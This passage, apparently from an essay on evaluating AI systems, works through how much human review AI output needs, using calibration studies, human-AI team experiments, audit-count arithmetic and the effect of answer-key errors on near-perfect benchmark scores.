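OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases alone and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its verdicts, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 therefore needed 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUC 0.68 against 0.60). Across all 16 systems, accuracy and this ability were practically unrelated.

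Both arrangements met the same target, but the one with Sonnet 5 had higher estimated reliability (85.6%, against 82.8% with GPT-5.4) and needed less review. The amount of review at one target is a noisy measure, however, because some systems give only a few distinct confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only workable choice was to review everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%.

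The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time with every system, and no clinician reviewed anything in the experiment. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, the average share of cases needing review across the range of targets rises from 53% to 76%. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need 81%, so Sonnet 5's also leaves more room for reviewers to become careless. But the fixed 90%, like Radpour's fixed 20%, doesn't allow for people changing how they work when the AI changes. Chatrath and colleagues do note that reviewers may do worse when a policy sends them only the harder cases.

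### Measuring people and AI together

The alternative is to measure what people achieve with the system. *ChatBench* (2025) compared users working alone, AI models working alone and users working with the models. The model-only test that came closest to the accuracy of users with AI was still off by 10 percentage points on average. Even a formula that used the separate accuracy of users and the model on each question predicted their combined accuracy poorly, with a correlation of about 0.6.

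The same AI can also be more useful in one workplace than in another. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker was more accurate alone than an AI that was right 85% of the time, and every worker did better with its recommendations. Only 24.7% of workers exceeded 85% accuracy with its help, and that share fell to 18.5% when a human-resources specialist could see how much they relied on it. The AI was the same in both cases, so no benchmark of it could have predicted the drop.

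Accuracy alone is not enough either, because people may gain time and lose accuracy. Lijo suggests calculating the cost of an escaped error at which the two cancel out:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

He applies this to a study in which consultants answered a business question that the study's designers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes and made about 0.245 more errors per task, which is 47 minutes saved per extra error. The AI was worth using on this question only if someone could find and fix a wrong answer in less time than that.

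Such a study needs a comparison group and someone to audit the finished work without knowing who used the AI. Its results also go out of date when the model changes, so buyers use benchmark scores instead.

### How many clean audits justify no longer checking

The decision to stop checking needs better evidence than a score. By Lijo's rule, it takes 352 clean audits on the user's own kind of task when the checking threshold, q†, is 0.85%. If the error rate were exactly q†, the chance of auditing k drafts and finding no error would be (1 − q†)^k. Setting this to 5% gives

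k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†

The number of audits needed rises with the time lost to a missed error. If a missed error loses 60 minutes, the threshold is 10% and 29 clean audits are enough. If it loses 6,000 minutes, about 3,590 clean audits are needed. One error among the audited drafts raises the requirement from 352 audits to about 560.

Many systems that should pass will fail. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% doesn't need checking at these stakes, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 70%. If the auditor finds only 80% of errors, the test requires about 440 drafts.

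The rule may be stricter than necessary, because stopping slightly too early does little harm. At an error rate of 2%, a user who leaves drafts unread loses only about 2.5 minutes per draft compared with the best amount of checking. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes 149 clean audits, less than half the number the rule requires, so a user who can accept that possible loss could stop there.

A benchmark score can't replace these audits, even if the benchmark has thousands of questions, because the questions are not the user's tasks and an average can hide large differences in error rate between them. Suppose a system has an error rate of 0.5% on nine tenths of the questions and 5.5% on the rest, which is 1% overall. Someone whose work resembles the difficult tenth would lose 33 minutes per unread draft in Lijo's example, rather than the 6 minutes calculated from the overall rate. A model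 may also have seen public test questions during training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own benchmark, which reuses public datasets.

### A test at its ceiling

The company briefs in Lijo's experiment amount to a small benchmark, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, got all 140 right. We still can't tell from this perfect score whether anyone should read the briefs.

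By Lijo's rule, about 67 clean audits show that the error rate is below 4.5%, the rate at which a full check became worthwhile in his experiment. He concludes that 140 clean briefs would have justified skipping the review. That number would be too few at the 0.85% threshold in his other example.

Even the weaker conclusion depends on treating the briefs as independent, which Lijo calls generous because they cover only 20 sets of company filings. If a model that gets one brief right would nearly always get the others from the same set of filings right, the evidence is equivalent to closer to 20 audits than 140. With 20 clean audits, the error rate could be as high as 14%. So a perfect score on 140 items might not be enough to justify ending checks, even at the lower stakes.

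The answer key could be wrong too. Lijo compared it with the printed financial statements for a sample of 30 companies, and all twelve figures matched for each one. By the same arithmetic, up to 9.5% of the companies could still have a wrong entry. A wrong entry would usually make a correct draft look wrong, and no draft disagreed with the key, which is reassuring. But if the draft and the key copied the same wrong number, the error would be scored as correct.

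Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models approach a perfect score. Suppose 1% of the key's answers are wrong, and models' mistakes never match those wrong answers. A model with a true error rate of 1% then appears to have an error rate of about 2%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% appears to have about 1.1%. A tenfold reduction in errors therefore looks like less than a twofold one. No model could score above 99% without having memorised the key, so a higher score would be a reason for suspicion.

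Faulty labels can make a model's error rate look much higher than it is. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were due to faulty labels. If that share is typical, the model's true error rate is about 5% instead of 13.6%, although with a sample of 20 it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Checking only apparent errors gives an incomplete correction, because it misses cases where the model agreed with a wrong label.

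### When it is better to remove the reviewer

A user who reads carefully can only gain from having the option to check. But in practice, an organisation may have to choose between a reviewer who barely looks and no reviewer, and if the AI is accurate enough, having no reviewer is better.

Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each draft and finds 18% of the errors, as Lijo's search law predicts. If 10% of drafts contain an error, she saves almost 11 minutes per draft. At a 1% error rate, she saves barely more than the minute she spends, and at 0.5% she saves only about half a minute. If she also spoils one correct draft in 200, and a spoiled draft wastes as much time as a missed error, she loses about 3 more minutes per draft on average. Her review then saves time overall only if the AI's error rate is above about 3.6%.

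Experimental evidence suggests that people add little to a much stronger AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used questions on which the AI was about 19 percentage points more accurate than people. With more than 420 participants, the best way of combining their answers with the AI's reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate when the AI was right, but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed. Chatrath and colleagues' formula similarly implies that if reviewers are right 90% of the time, sending them the work of an AI that is right 95% of the time makes the result worse.

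People can sometimes improve on what an AI achieves alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made ordering decisions with a language model's advice outscored both people without the model and the model alone, beating the better of the two by about 10%. The researchers tested only three inventory problems, but the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. An organisation that removed those people because the model was good would have lost money, and it could find this out only by comparing the team with the model alone on its own work.

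Removing the reviewer also means that nobody would notice if the AI got worse, a drawback that the accuracy figures leave out. Bansal and colleagues warn that even a model that has been right in the past can fail unexpectedly when conditions change. An organisation could guard against this by having the reviewer audit some drafts thoroughly instead of glancing at every one. One-minute glances at 1,000 drafts take 1,000 minutes, which is enough time for about 66 audits of 15 minutes each. These audits catch 95% of the errors in the drafts they cover.

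At a 1% error rate, the glances would catch about two of the ten errors and the audits would probably catch one at most, so audits are worse at filtering out errors. But if the error rate rose to 5%, the 66 audits would find about three errors and have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The organisation would then know that it had to start reading drafts again. A bored reviewer might not draw that conclusion from finding a few more errors than usual.

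Chatrath and colleagues require a new test whenever the model, its tools or the kind of cases changes materially, because the earlier result applies only to the system tested. At 66 audits per 1,000 drafts, an organisation needs about 5,300 drafts to collect 352 audits. If it produces fewer than that between model updates, it will never have enough evidence to stop checking by Lijo's rule.
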